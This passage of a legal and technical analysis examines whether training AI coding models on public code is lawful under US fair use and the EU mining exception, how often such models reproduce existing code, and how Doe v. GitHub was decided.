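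At the first of her October 2026 hearings, Judge Lee appeared open to the fair-use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported.

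### Whether developers need the code they copy

Accolade and Connectix won partly because they had to copy. Ross cited the software cases but lost on this point, because it could have written its training questions from about ten million copyright-free judgments. It used the headnotes because that was easier. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", the court wrote, in a line Brinsa highlights.

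A company can't build a coding model without code, but it is less clear whether it needs code that it has no permission to copy. The Comma models did well on coding tests for their size without any such code. An author whose unlicensed project ended up in a training set could argue that openly licensed code was the developer's equivalent of those free judgments. The developer would answer that there isn't enough openly licensed code to train a leading model, and that a model trained without much of the world's public code would be worse at working with that code, although nobody has shown how much worse.

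Training also differs from the copying in the software cases. Accolade studied Sega's programs to find a few technical requirements and ignored the rest. A model trained on code learns such requirements, but it also learns how programmers name things, arrange files and write comments, some of which is expression that copyright protects. Developers of coding models still have a stronger basis for citing *Sega* than developers who train on novels. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that when the trial judge in *Ross* ruled against the company in February 2025, he distinguished the earlier cases partly because they concerned functional computer code.

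### The functional nature of code

Copyright protects factual and functional works less strongly than creative ones, so the second fair use factor should help developers of coding models more than it helped Anthropic or Meta. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court began with this factor and found that declaring code is further from the core of copyright than most computer programs.

Google v. Oracle helps AI developers less than it first appears, because the Court saw more room for creativity in implementing code than in declaring code, and almost everything a coding model trains on is implementing code. Source files also contain comments and documentation, which are ordinary prose.

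Protection for a short function also depends on a rule called merger. If there are only a few sensible ways to express an idea, copyright doesn't protect any of them, because protecting the wording would amount to protecting the idea. Programmers often face this situation, because a language's syntax and the need for efficiency leave few ways to write a five-line function. The Third Circuit rejected Ross's argument that the headnotes were too close to the underlying judgments to deserve protection. Authors Alliance, which represents authors who favour wide access to their work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got merger wrong. If other courts apply merger as narrowly to code, more short functions will count as protected.

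The second factor seldom decides a case. It slightly favoured Ross, which lost, and went against Anthropic and Meta, which won.

### Copying whole files

Training normally takes complete files, and usually complete repositories. Courts have never decided the third fair use factor, the amount copied, by percentage, so copying complete works does not necessarily defeat a developer's fair use defense. Accolade won after copying entire games, and Google won after copying about 0.4% of the Java code. Ross lost despite pointing out that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, because the court regarded each headnote as a complete work and saw no need for Ross to copy any.

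Judges ask whether the copier took a reasonable amount for its purpose, and how much of the work then reached the public. On the first question, a coding model learns more from a whole file than from a fragment, because a function often makes sense only alongside the definitions above it.

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude had given their text to users, and experts in *Kadrey* could not get Llama to produce more than about fifty words from any of the books. But the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* said that Copilot had returned their own code almost verbatim. A court deciding fair use in a similar case would have evidence that neither Judge Alsup in *Bartz* nor Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey* had.

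### Whether unpaid training costs authors licence fees

The fourth fair use factor concerns harm to the market for the original, and the main dispute is whether that harm includes lost licensing fees. AI companies now pay some publishers and websites for training material. Authors argue that a company that trains without paying deprives them of such a fee.

The usual objection to finding a use unfair because the author lost a licensing fee is that the reasoning is circular. A developer owes a fee only if the law requires permission, and the law requires permission only if the use is unfair. A judge who counts the lost fee against the developer has therefore already assumed that the use is unfair. Every fair use would fail that test, because the owner could always say that the copier should have paid.

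Judge Alsup wrote that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to a market in licences for training. Judge Chhabria similarly held that fees for a transformative use don't count as lost income, though he thought market harm would often defeat developers' fair use defence for another reason.

A line of cases starting with *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) supports the other side. Scientists at Texaco had been photocopying journal articles for their files. The Second Circuit acknowledged that the licensing argument was circular, and dealt with this by counting only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a central agency, so the court counted the lost licensing revenue. The trial judge in *Ross* went further, treating harm to a potential market for AI training data as enough. Sag (2025), in *Thomson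 Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticises this reasoning for relying without qualification on an old Supreme Court remark about the importance of the fourth factor. On appeal, fifteen law professors (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) defended the licensing argument in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* and denied that it was circular.

The Third Circuit's own summary of its holding rests on Ross's wish to compete directly and on the similarity of purpose. Mills reports a broader ruling, that fair use is unavailable wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, which goes beyond that summary. Brinsa's account of the fourth fair use factor also emphasizes substitution, since Ross was building a replacement for Westlaw in Westlaw's own market.

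The reasoning in *Texaco* is still partly circular, because publishers built that licensing system on the assumption that they had the right to charge. But a court can reasonably treat a working market as evidence that paying is practical, which matters to whether it is fair to excuse someone from paying. AI companies' deals are weaker evidence than they look, because in many of them the company is paying for access to material that isn't freely available, or for a convenient feed of it, which it would pay for even if training needed no permission.

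The US Copyright Office concluded in a May 2025 report on generative AI training that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes. The Office said that unlicensed training should count against a developer where a licensing market can meet its needs. If the barriers to licensing prove insurmountable for some kind of work, there is no functioning market to harm, and this part of the fair-use test may favour the developer. The report does not bind courts.

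Public code comes close to the Office's second case. A large project may have hundreds of copyright owners, many of them impossible to reach. A training set contains millions of projects, and no existing organization could license them all.

### Market harm when the code is free

An author who releases a library under the MIT License has no sales of copies to lose. The author also cannot easily claim a lost training fee, because the license already lets everyone copy the library for free. The same is largely true of the GPL, which sets no conditions on copies that stay in-house. So for most open-source code, the lost-fee argument fails whether or not it is circular.

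In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court recognised that open-source authors can gain economically from their work without royalties, for instance by winning users, building a reputation and receiving improvements from strangers. A company had copied free software for controlling model trains into its own product without the credits the licence required. The fourth fair use factor covers a work's "value" as well as its market, so a maintainer could try to show that an AI model's output takes away credit or contributions. No court has yet accepted that argument in a case about training. It also fits output better than training, because the loss occurs when a user receives the code without the author's name.

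Chhabria's theory of market dilution is another argument for requiring permission. He argued that a model trained on books can harm their authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it doesn't copy a sentence. Alsup disagreed and compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria answered that no child can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time.

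The market dilution argument is weaker for code than for novels. A programmer who used to install a date library may now ask a model to write the function, and the library loses a user. But if the new function shares only a purpose with the library, it competes by doing the same job, which copyright has always left other programmers free to do. The court accepted this kind of competition when Connectix took customers from Sony.

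Companies that sell the same code they give away would suffer the clearest financial harm. Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, is available at no charge under copyleft licences, but customers who don't want to share their own source code, as copyleft can require, can buy a commercial licence. If a coding model gives these customers close copies of the toolkit's functions without any conditions, some may stop paying. That loss would occur in an existing market, so it doesn't depend on assuming a right to charge for training.

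Most other maintainers would have trouble collecting anything even if they won. US law lets copyright owners choose a fixed award per work instead of proving their losses, but only if they registered the work in time. Otherwise, they have to prove their losses or show the infringer's profits from that code, and a single library's share of a model's profits is very hard to establish.

### The EU exception for text and data mining

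The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Article 4 covers anyone, including companies, with lawful access to the material, unless its owner has reserved the right to mine it. Those relying on Article 4 may keep copies for as long as the mining requires.

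Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive expressly covers the copying and adaptation of computer programs, but Article 3, its exception for scientific research, does not mention the separate directive that protects programs. A university that trains a model on source code may therefore have to rely on the same exception as a company and respect the same opt-outs.

Legislators wrote the directive before chatbots became popular, and some authors argue that training a generative model isn't mining at all. The EU's later AI Act suggests that it is, because it requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4, which would make little sense if the article didn't apply to training. According to the Act's preamble, this duty covers anyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever they trained it. Copyright is territorial, though,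 so an author would normally have to sue under American law over copies made in California.

### How an author can reserve the right

The reservation must be express and made "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content publicly available online. The directive's preamble lists metadata and a website's terms and conditions as suitable places.

Courts in Hamburg have considered what counts as "machine-readable" in a photographer's case against LAION, a non-profit that compiled a large dataset of links to images. The agency hosting the photograph had banned automated collection in its website terms, in plain English. In 2024 the lower court suggested that this might be enough, since software can now understand plain language. In December 2025 the appeals court ruled for LAION and took a stricter view, finding that the photographer hadn't shown that the technology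 of 2021, when LAION collected the image, could interpret such a sentence. By that reasoning, a plain-English notice in a README could be ineffective for a dataset compiled in 2021 but valid for one compiled today. A maintainer who wants certainty could use a signal that crawlers already look for, such as robots.txt, and repeat it in the files so that every copy includes it.

Only the owner of the rights can reserve them, so a maintainer normally can't do it for contributors' code.

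### Whether a copyleft licence is a reservation

Some copyleft authors see their licence as already a reservation of rights, because it allows use only on certain terms. The GPL, for example, forbids anyone to copy or modify the program except as the licence provides. The licence is also machine-readable, since licence scanners such as BigCode's recognise its text.

The right to mine must be reserved "expressly", and the GPL doesn't mention mining or any similar use. Version 3 also acknowledges rights of fair use or any "other equivalent, as provided by copyright law", which naturally includes a statutory exception for mining. The better reading is that a copyleft licence alone does not reserve the right, though a court could disagree.

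Copyleft authors would gain less from winning this argument than they might hope, because a reservation removes the exception but leaves the developer with whatever permission the licence gives. The GPL already permits copying in-house. Reservations therefore matter most for code with no licence.

### Memorised works inside a model

Even a developer who respects every opt-out may not be fully protected from copyright claims. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided a case that GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, brought against OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models store no texts, only numerical values that reflect the whole training set, and that users are responsible for what they ask for.

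The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that if a short prompt reliably makes the model output the lyrics, the model's weights contain them, even though they take the form of probabilities, and are therefore a copy in the legal sense. It held that the mining exception covered the copies OpenAI made while preparing its training data, because those served analysis, but not memorisation, which takes the work itself and not just information about it. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The ruling was open to appeal when issued.

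A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an image generator. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, it held that a model's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training, because the weights did not store the photographs. Both judgments can stand because the courts applied different laws and had different evidence. The Munich court had evidence of specific songs that the model had reproduced nearly in full.

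The Munich reasoning would largely apply to code. If a short prompt reliably makes a model reproduce a GPL-covered function, the weights contain a copy of that function, and the mining exception doesn't cover that copy. The developer would have to rely on the licence and meet its conditions, at least for that function. The exception would still cover code that the model has learned from but cannot reproduce.

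A case before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, could confirm or overturn this. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. In April 2025 the Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot involves copying, whether the Article 4 exception for text and data mining covers it if so, and whether the provider is responsible when an answer matches a protected text. The case was still pending at the end of 2025. The publisher relies partly on a special right for news publications that code authors don't have, but the questions about copying and mining also apply to source code.

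## How often models reproduce existing code

Most code that models write is not copied from an existing file. In 2021, GitHub found that Copilot reproduced existing code about once in every 11,000 suggestions. Some current models copy far more when they write a whole program. In a 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rebuilt 186 open-source projects from descriptions, and in 30 of them more than half of its code overlapped with the original. The results differ because the studies used different models and tasks and defined copying differently.

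### Why models memorise some code and not the rest

To reproduce a passage exactly, a model must be nearly certain of every token. If it samples from its predictions and gives each correct token in a 60-token function a probability of 0.9, it will write out the whole function about once in 550 attempts. At 0.999, it will succeed about 94 times in 100. Training on a single copy of a file seldom raises the probabilities that high, but training on hundreds of copies can.

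The recitations that GitHub (2021) found fit this explanation. All 41 passages appeared in at least ten training files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. Research reviewed in *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, likewise suggests that models need substantial repetition to memorise text word for word. Such repetition is common in public code, and *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 70% of the code on GitHub is cloned from existing repositories.

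Licence headers, the comments at the top of a file that name its owner and terms, are an extreme case of reproduction. Programmers paste the same wording into many files, and an empty file has no surrounding code to make other output more likely. Copilot once suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. A model that reproduces a licence word for word may still not link it to the code it covers.

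*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences, averaged over particular models and methods. It also warns that failing to extract a passage doesn't prove the model hasn't memorised it.

### What counts as a match

The simplest test checks for an unbroken run of identical tokens. In its 2021 study, GitHub required a run of 60 "words", or about six lines of code, counting brackets and punctuation but ignoring spaces and line breaks. If a model returns the date-parsing function from earlier but renames `text` to `s`, the run breaks wherever the new name appears, so the test may miss the copy. The test also flags text that nobody owns, such as a list of prime numbers.

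Clone detection can match code even when it has been changed. Type I clones differ only in spacing and comments, Type II clones also differ in names, and Type III clones also have some altered statements. Type IV clones do the same job with different code. The surest way to find them is to run both functions on the same inputs and compare the results. Since copyright doesn't protect what a function does, a Type IV match is weak evidence of infringement.

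A close match can also be a coincidence, because programmers often write the same short function independently. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the concept of "striking similarity" from US copyright law, which means a resemblance so close that it rules out independent creation. To find that threshold for code, the researchers had WizardCoder, a model with public training data, complete 10,000 Python functions it had trained on and 10,000 it had not. Some completions of the unseen functions were identical to the originals, so similar text alone did not prove copying.

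Xu and colleagues settled on four conditions:

- the original function's body is longer than ten lines;
- its cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many paths the program can take through it, is above 3;
- the two texts score above 0.6 out of 1 for similarity;
- they share at least one identical comment.

Only 24 completions met all four criteria, and all were of functions from the training data. A second trial used new functions and added another model. This time 33 completions met the criteria, again all of functions from the training data. Five developers and three copyright lawyers then examined the 33 pairs without knowing where they came from. On average, they ruled out independent creation in 32.

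The standard produces very few false positives but misses a lot of copying. For example, it doesn't count a verbatim copy of a ten-line function or a copy of a 200-line function that has no comments.

### The measurements of 2021 and 2024

GitHub's data came from an internal trial in which nearly 300 employees used Copilot for their daily work. They received 453,780 Python suggestions, of which 473 had a 60-word overlap with the training data. GitHub's researcher sorted these by hand and found that 288 were near-repeats of another flagged suggestion, and 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists or the obvious way of doing something. The remaining 41 were recitations, or one per user every ten weeks.

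GitHub was assessing its own product, but it published the flagged passages so that others could classify them differently. A bigger limitation is that Copilot recited code mostly near the start of files, while professionals spend most of their time further into existing files, where the context is distinctive. Students and people writing short scripts would probably have seen more recitation.

For the LiCoEval benchmark, Xu and colleagues chose 4,187 Python functions from files that many projects had copied. They gave 14 models each function without its body and asked them to write the body. When a completion was strikingly similar to the original, they asked the model which licence applied.

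The share of output strikingly similar to existing code ranged from zero to 2.17% across the models. Among the three models best at coding, it was 1.12% for GPT-4o, 2.01% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.88% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. GPT-4o named the right licence for 74% of its matches and Claude for 69%, while DeepSeek never did. Only 25 matches across all the models were to copyleft code. Claude named the licence correctly for two of these, and the other models for none. StarCoder2, whose makers had excluded copyleft files from its training data, produced 13 matches, all to permissively licensed code.

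Those rates don't apply to ordinary programming, because the functions were among the most copied in open source and the models received their exact opening lines. Some of the licence answers may also have been easy. The prompt format includes the comments at the top of the file, where these files state their licence, so if the licence line stayed in, the answer was already in the prompt.

### Current models and agents

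Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, tested four open models, including StarCoder and two versions of OLMo-3, on functions from their training data. They selected functions with logic an owner might want to protect, such as hard-coded business rules, and prompted each model with the function's first line and some of the code before it. They gave the same prompt to a version of the model that had not yet been through the stage of training that included these functions. They counted a match only if this comparison model did not also produce one, which removes most coincidences.

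By this measure, the models reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word. They reproduced the behaviour of another 0.3% to 3.4% in code that looked different. In one case, OLMo-3 wrote a completely restructured program that contained the same values the original function assigned to particular cities. Text comparison would have missed 92% of the functions that the team caught by running the code.

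Python functions that the larger OLMo-3 model reproduced closely had an average of 4.8 near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions whose behaviour it reproduced with different code had few textual duplicates but an average of 83 others with similar meaning, compared with 14. Deleting near-identical files, as BigCode does, therefore reduces word-for-word copying much more than copying of logic. Copied logic matters less when the training code is public than when it is a company's confidential code.

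In *E2E-SWE*, Meta researchers Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) described 186 open-source projects in plain language and had agents using 13 models write each one from an empty folder, without internet access. They then split the generated code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens, each slightly longer than a line, and calculated the share that also occurred in the original project.

| Model | Highest overlap on any project | Projects above 50% | Projects above 75% |
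|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Eight other models | 33% or less | 0 | 0 |

Any two solutions will overlap somewhat if the description fixes the names of commands and functions. That can't explain the top rows, because OpenAI's three models worked from the same descriptions and their overlap never exceeded 23%. The best explanation is that some of the Claude models had memorised large parts of these projects. Even so, Claude Fable 5 passed all of a project's tests no more often when its overlap was above 50%, and Claude Opus 5 did so only 9.6 percentage points more often.

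These projects are fairly popular, with a median of 776 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), but they are not as widespread as the GPL. Either current models memorise with less repetition than Copilot needed in 2021, or their training data contains many copies of such projects. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies don't publish the data. Ding and colleagues did not look at licences, and they ran each model only once per project for this measurement. Their employer makes Muse Spark, the model with the lowest maximum overlap, at 11%.

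No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated GitHub's count of recitations in everyday work with a current model or agent. Meeus and colleagues prompted models with the beginnings of real files, and Ding and colleagues asked for replicas of existing projects. Both tasks are more likely to produce copying than most programming is. The closest thing to a current figure for ordinary use is GitHub's statement in its documentation that typically less than 1% of Copilot suggestions match public code.

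### What to expect from 10,000 suggestions

The table shows what happens when a team accepts 10,000 suggestions from a coding model, first at GitHub's 2021 rate for flagged suggestions, 0.104%, and then at the 1% ceiling given in the documentation. Both calculations assume that the mix of matches is the one GitHub found in 2021, and that people accept matching suggestions as often as others.

| Kind of match | At 0.104% | At 1% |
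|---|---|---|
| Near-repeat of another match | 6 | 61 |
| Repetitive, standard or obvious code | 3 | 30 |
| Recitation | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 100 |

At the lower rate, the team has about four distinct passages to worry about, and three of them are probably too ordinary for copyright. GitHub's examples included the Greek alphabet, a search pattern that matches a row of numbers by repeating the same few characters sixteen times, and the usual code for reading a list from a Wikipedia page with a popular library. Copyright does not protect facts or standard lists, and the merger rule discussed earlier probably excludes the Wikipedia code too.

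Even the recitation may be harmless, for example if it is the text of the GPL, which anyone may copy word for word. Copilot also recited a solution to a robotics assignment. A student or teacher probably owns that solution, but it had appeared online in several versions, so the team might never find out who the owner is.

At 1% the split is less reliable, because GitHub's current tools flag matches of about 150 characters, or roughly four lines. That is shorter than the 60 words used in 2021, so more of the matches would probably be too short or too ordinary to protect. Anyone who wanted to charge authors' fees based on the number of matches would have to sort them this way first.

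### Filters and code references

In June 2022 GitHub gave Copilot users a filter that blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). The filter also blocks code that the user could lawfully have used with the required notice. The following year GitHub (2023) introduced code referencing, which allows matching suggestions and shows the user which repositories contain the code and under what licences. A developer who accepts an MIT-licensed function can then add the missing copyright line.

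GitHub's code referencing has several gaps. It compares suggestions with an index of public repositories on GitHub that is refreshed every few months, so it can miss recent code and code hosted elsewhere. Inside a code editor, it checks a suggestion only if the user accepts it unchanged. It can also miss modified copies. Xu and colleagues quote a programmer, T. Davis, who complained in October 2022 that Copilot was still emitting "large chunks of my copyrighted code" with the filter on.

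The listed repository may not be the original source either. If someone pasted GPL code into an MIT-licensed project, code referencing may show the user the MIT License. In *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) traced copied files across nearly all public code and found that 39.4% of the project pairs they linked were at risk of breaching a licence. The usual compliance tools, which read a project's list of declared dependencies, would have detected only 2.43% of the copying.

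According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the "Block" setting has no effect on the coding agent, which works unattended in the background. The agent instead records matches in its session log, with links to the original code. Someone has to read the log to find them, although much of the appeal of such an agent is that nobody has to follow its work line by line.

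### Indemnities and the terms of AI tools

Some vendors promise to defend customers whom a copyright owner sues over generated code. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets conditions on its promise. Copilot customers must either set the filter to "Block" or comply with the licences that code referencing cites. Companies that build their own coding tools on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service must instruct the model not to infringe, turn on the detection of protected code, test for copied output and keep the results to show Microsoft if a claim arises.

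The Copilot condition works poorly for agents because a company that chose "Block" has met the wording, but its agent may still have delivered matching code. It is prudent to treat the licence of every match in the log as cited and comply with it.

Individual programmers generally get no such protection. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) extended the indemnity to trial versions of its features, but only for large customers. Individual users promise to cover GitHub's costs. An indemnity also doesn't help the code's author, whose name is still missing from the copy. The plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub* sued over that omission.

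Open-source projects that accept AI-written contributions also have to consider whether the vendor's terms restrict the code. In August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts hundreds of open-source projects, reviewed the terms of dozens of tools. Its draft table, which is not yet official guidance, sorts the tools by whether their terms limit the output in ways that conflict with the Open Source Definition. The table lists no conflict for the ordinary plans of Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor, but it lists one for the free plan of Tabnine, another coding assistant, because Tabnine doesn't intend that plan for commercial use.

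StarCoder2 is also in the problem group if people run it themselves, because its licence restricts use and requires them to pass the restrictions on. Yet BigCode lets anyone search the model's training data for copied passages, which the makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not. The review does not consider this difference because it covers only the vendor's terms. A contributor whose tool passes the review must still check whether its code belongs to somebody else. The foundation describes a vendor's indemnity as "a benefit, not a clearance".

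## Doe v. GitHub: attribution missing from generated code

GitHub put Copilot on general sale in June 2022. That November, programmers filed a lawsuit in federal court in northern California against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, which had built the underlying model. They wanted to represent everyone in the United States who had put code in a public GitHub repository since 2015 under one of the open-source licences the site suggests. Judge Jon Tigar let them sue anonymously, as J. Does, after their lawyers received violent threats.

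The programmers said Copilot was giving users their code without the notices that the licences require. The first complaint made twelve claims, including fraud and breach of GitHub's privacy policy. The two most important were that the companies had broken the open-source licences, which the programmers treated as contracts, and that they had removed copyright management information (CMI), meaning the author names, copyright notices and licence terms attached to a work. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects CMI.

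The programmers never claimed that Copilot's output infringed their copyright, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out when it opposed them on appeal (EFF, 2025).

### Why the programmers did not sue for infringement

An infringement claim would have been hard to bring. US authors must register a work with the Copyright Office before they can sue over copying, and few open-source authors do. The companies would have pleaded fair use. They could also have argued that each function Copilot returned was too short or too ordinary for copyright to protect.

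A CMI claim avoids most of these problems. Bersh (2026), writing in the *Stanford Law Review*, explains that section 1202 has no fair-use defence, doesn't require proof that copyright protects the work, and carries heavy damages. Most courts don't require registration either. Bersh argues that these advantages are a reason to keep the section narrow, because otherwise the question of whether AI companies may use copyrighted work would be "sidelined by a statute never meant to decide it".

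### What section 1202(b) prohibits

Section 1202(b) makes it unlawful to do any of the following without permission from the copyright owner or the law:

1. intentionally remove or alter CMI;
2. distribute CMI, knowing that somebody has removed or altered it;
3. distribute copies of a work, knowing that somebody has removed or altered its CMI.

Suppose a company downloads the date-parsing file from earlier, deletes the line naming its author and ships the file in a product. Deleting the line breaks the first rule, and shipping the file breaks the third. If the company replaces the author's name with its own, shipping the false notice may break the second.

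The person must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement (quoted in Contreras 2026, lecture slides on AI and copyright). The Ninth Circuit read this requirement strictly in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), where photographers complained that software for property listings stripped identifying data from their pictures. They lost because they couldn't show that the company knew this would lead to infringement, and a general possibility that it might was not enough.

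A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proof of loss. Statutory damages for ordinary infringement are counted per work, however many copies the infringer makes. In their first complaint, the plaintiffs assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one offending suggestion, and counted three violations per suggestion, for the missing credit, notice and licence terms. That came to 3.6 million violations and at least $9 billion in damages.

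That figure assumed very little copying. The rate in GitHub's 2021 trial was about five recitations per user per year. At that rate, the complaint's arithmetic gives statutory damages of at least $37,500 per user per year, far more than anyone pays for Copilot.

### Judge Tigar's three rulings

In May 2023 Judge Tigar dismissed ten of the twelve claims, most with permission to refile. He allowed the licence claim and the CMI claim under the first and third prohibitions to proceed. Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) explains that he found it plausible that the companies had designed their tools to leave CMI out of the output. But because none of the programmers had shown Copilot returning their own code, they could seek an order against future copying but not money.

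The programmers then tested Copilot on their own files. A fifth plaintiff joined, and three of the five found matches. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes the matches, with the code redacted. Given the opening lines of Doe 2's GPL-licensed code, Copilot returned the rest with a few cosmetic changes. Given the first of Doe 5's software tests and the name of the second, it wrote out the second verbatim. Doe 1's MIT-licensed code had features that appeared in no other source file on GitHub, so Doe 1 argued that Copilot could only have learned them from that code.

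The companies objected that the programmers had manufactured their own injury and that no real user would type such prompts. The judge said that might be true, but it didn't stop these three programmers from seeking damages. He cited an old Supreme Court case that allowed people who test landlords for discrimination to sue over what they find.

The judge dismissed the CMI claim in the same order, holding that section 1202(b) requires an identical copy. The programmers' complaint had weakened their case by describing Copilot's output as often verbatim but "even more often" a modification. He also dismissed five state-law claims, including unjust enrichment and negligence, because they duplicated rights that federal copyright law already governs. The programmers had not made a claim for copyright infringement.

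The programmers amended their complaint again in January 2024, adding that verbatim copies would become more likely as the models grew. The research they cited had also found that Copilot rarely emits memorised code in ordinary use. On 24 June 2024 Judge Tigar dismissed the CMI claim for good. According to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*, he noted that the programmers had not identified a "single example" of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work.

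Doe 5's second test seems to be such an example. Contreras's summary of the January ruling suggests that it didn't count because Copilot returned snippets, and a snippet is not a copy of the program it comes from. On that approach, hardly any output from a coding tool could meet the standard, because users almost never ask for a whole program that already exists.

### The disagreement over identical copies

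Trial courts had split on this question for years, and no appeals court had settled it. The losing side must normally wait until a case is over to appeal, but a trial judge can certify a legal question for an early appeal if it could control the outcome and there is real room for disagreement. According to Sinatra's *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (2024), the judge certified this question on 27 September 2024. The rest of the case stopped while the Ninth Circuit considered it.

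In *Petition for Permission to Appeal Order Certified Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)*, Saveri, Butterick, Pritt and colleagues (2024) argued for the programmers that the word "identical" appears nowhere in the section. They added that programmers often write the copyright notice inside the source file, so deleting it changes the file and the copy can never be identical to the original. Read literally, the identicality rule would therefore excuse the removal that the section forbids.

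The earlier cases are easier to reconcile if the question is whether the defendant started from an existing copy.

| Case | What the defendant allegedly did | Identical copy required? |
|---|---|---|
| *Software Pricing Partners v. Geisman* | Altered a former employer's documents to look like his own | No |
| *Oracle v. Rimini* | Modified Oracle's source code and put its own name on it | No |
| *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone* | Sold jewellery that resembled the plaintiff's designs | Yes |
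| *Frost-Tsuji Architects v. Highway Inn* | Used building plans that resembled an earlier architect's | Yes |

In the first two cases, somebody took a marked document or file and changed the mark. In the other two, the plaintiff pointed to a similar product and inferred that a mark had gone missing. The dispute over Copilot's output looks more like the second pair.

The companies made this argument on appeal. They argued that the programmers were rebutting a position the companies hadn't taken, because the section applies only if someone removes CMI from an existing work, and Copilot hadn't done so.

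### Fears of a new right to credit

Author and publisher groups backed the programmers in a joint brief filed by the Authors Guild and three trade associations, including the scientific publishers' association STM. STM argues that the identicality rule conflicts with the section's wording and with treaties the United States has signed, and that it leaves written works especially exposed because they are easy to alter. Under the rule, a pirate who strips an author's name from an article could escape liability by also changing a few sentences.

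Groups on the other side feared that the programmers' reading of the section would create a general right to be credited, which EFF called a "freestanding right of attribution". American law gives such a right only to the makers of certain works of visual art. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to create a broader right through trademark law. Authors Alliance (2025) told the court that the section covers exact copies and large excerpts but not new adaptations.

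The programmers denied this in their last brief, *Appellants' Reply Brief* (Saveri, Young and Butterick, 2025). The knowledge requirement partly supports them. Someone who quotes a passage fairly and leaves out the credit isn't concealing an infringement, because there is none. But judges rarely decide at the start of a case what a defendant knew. An author or small developer facing damages of $2,500 or more per copy might pay to settle long before winning on that point. The opponents' fear was therefore reasonable, even if their reading of the programmers' position was harsh.

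Bersh proposed a middle course for language models, under which a company would be liable only for output that exactly matches its training data. Bersh reasoned that the removal of attribution is clear in those cases and that companies have the technical means to avoid it.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

Three judges heard the case on 11 February 2026. In *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies*, a report for the legal news service MLex, Miller and Robertson (2026) described the judges as sceptical of the programmers. On 16 September the judges affirmed the dismissal in an opinion by Judge Eric Miller.

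The companies first argued that the programmers had no standing, meaning no injury real enough to sue over. The court disagreed because the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution. In another AI case, a New York judge in 2024 dismissed a CMI claim by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI for lack of standing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits, listed the appeal for argument in March 2026.

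The programmers lost on the output theory, the claim that Copilot breaks section 1202(b) when it generates their code without their notices. The court held that Copilot removes nothing when it does this, and Miller reasoned that the output is a new work that never contained the notice. The court wrote that someone who makes a new work without CMI "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything", in a passage quoted in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026; the headline misnames the court). The judges were unwilling to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims".

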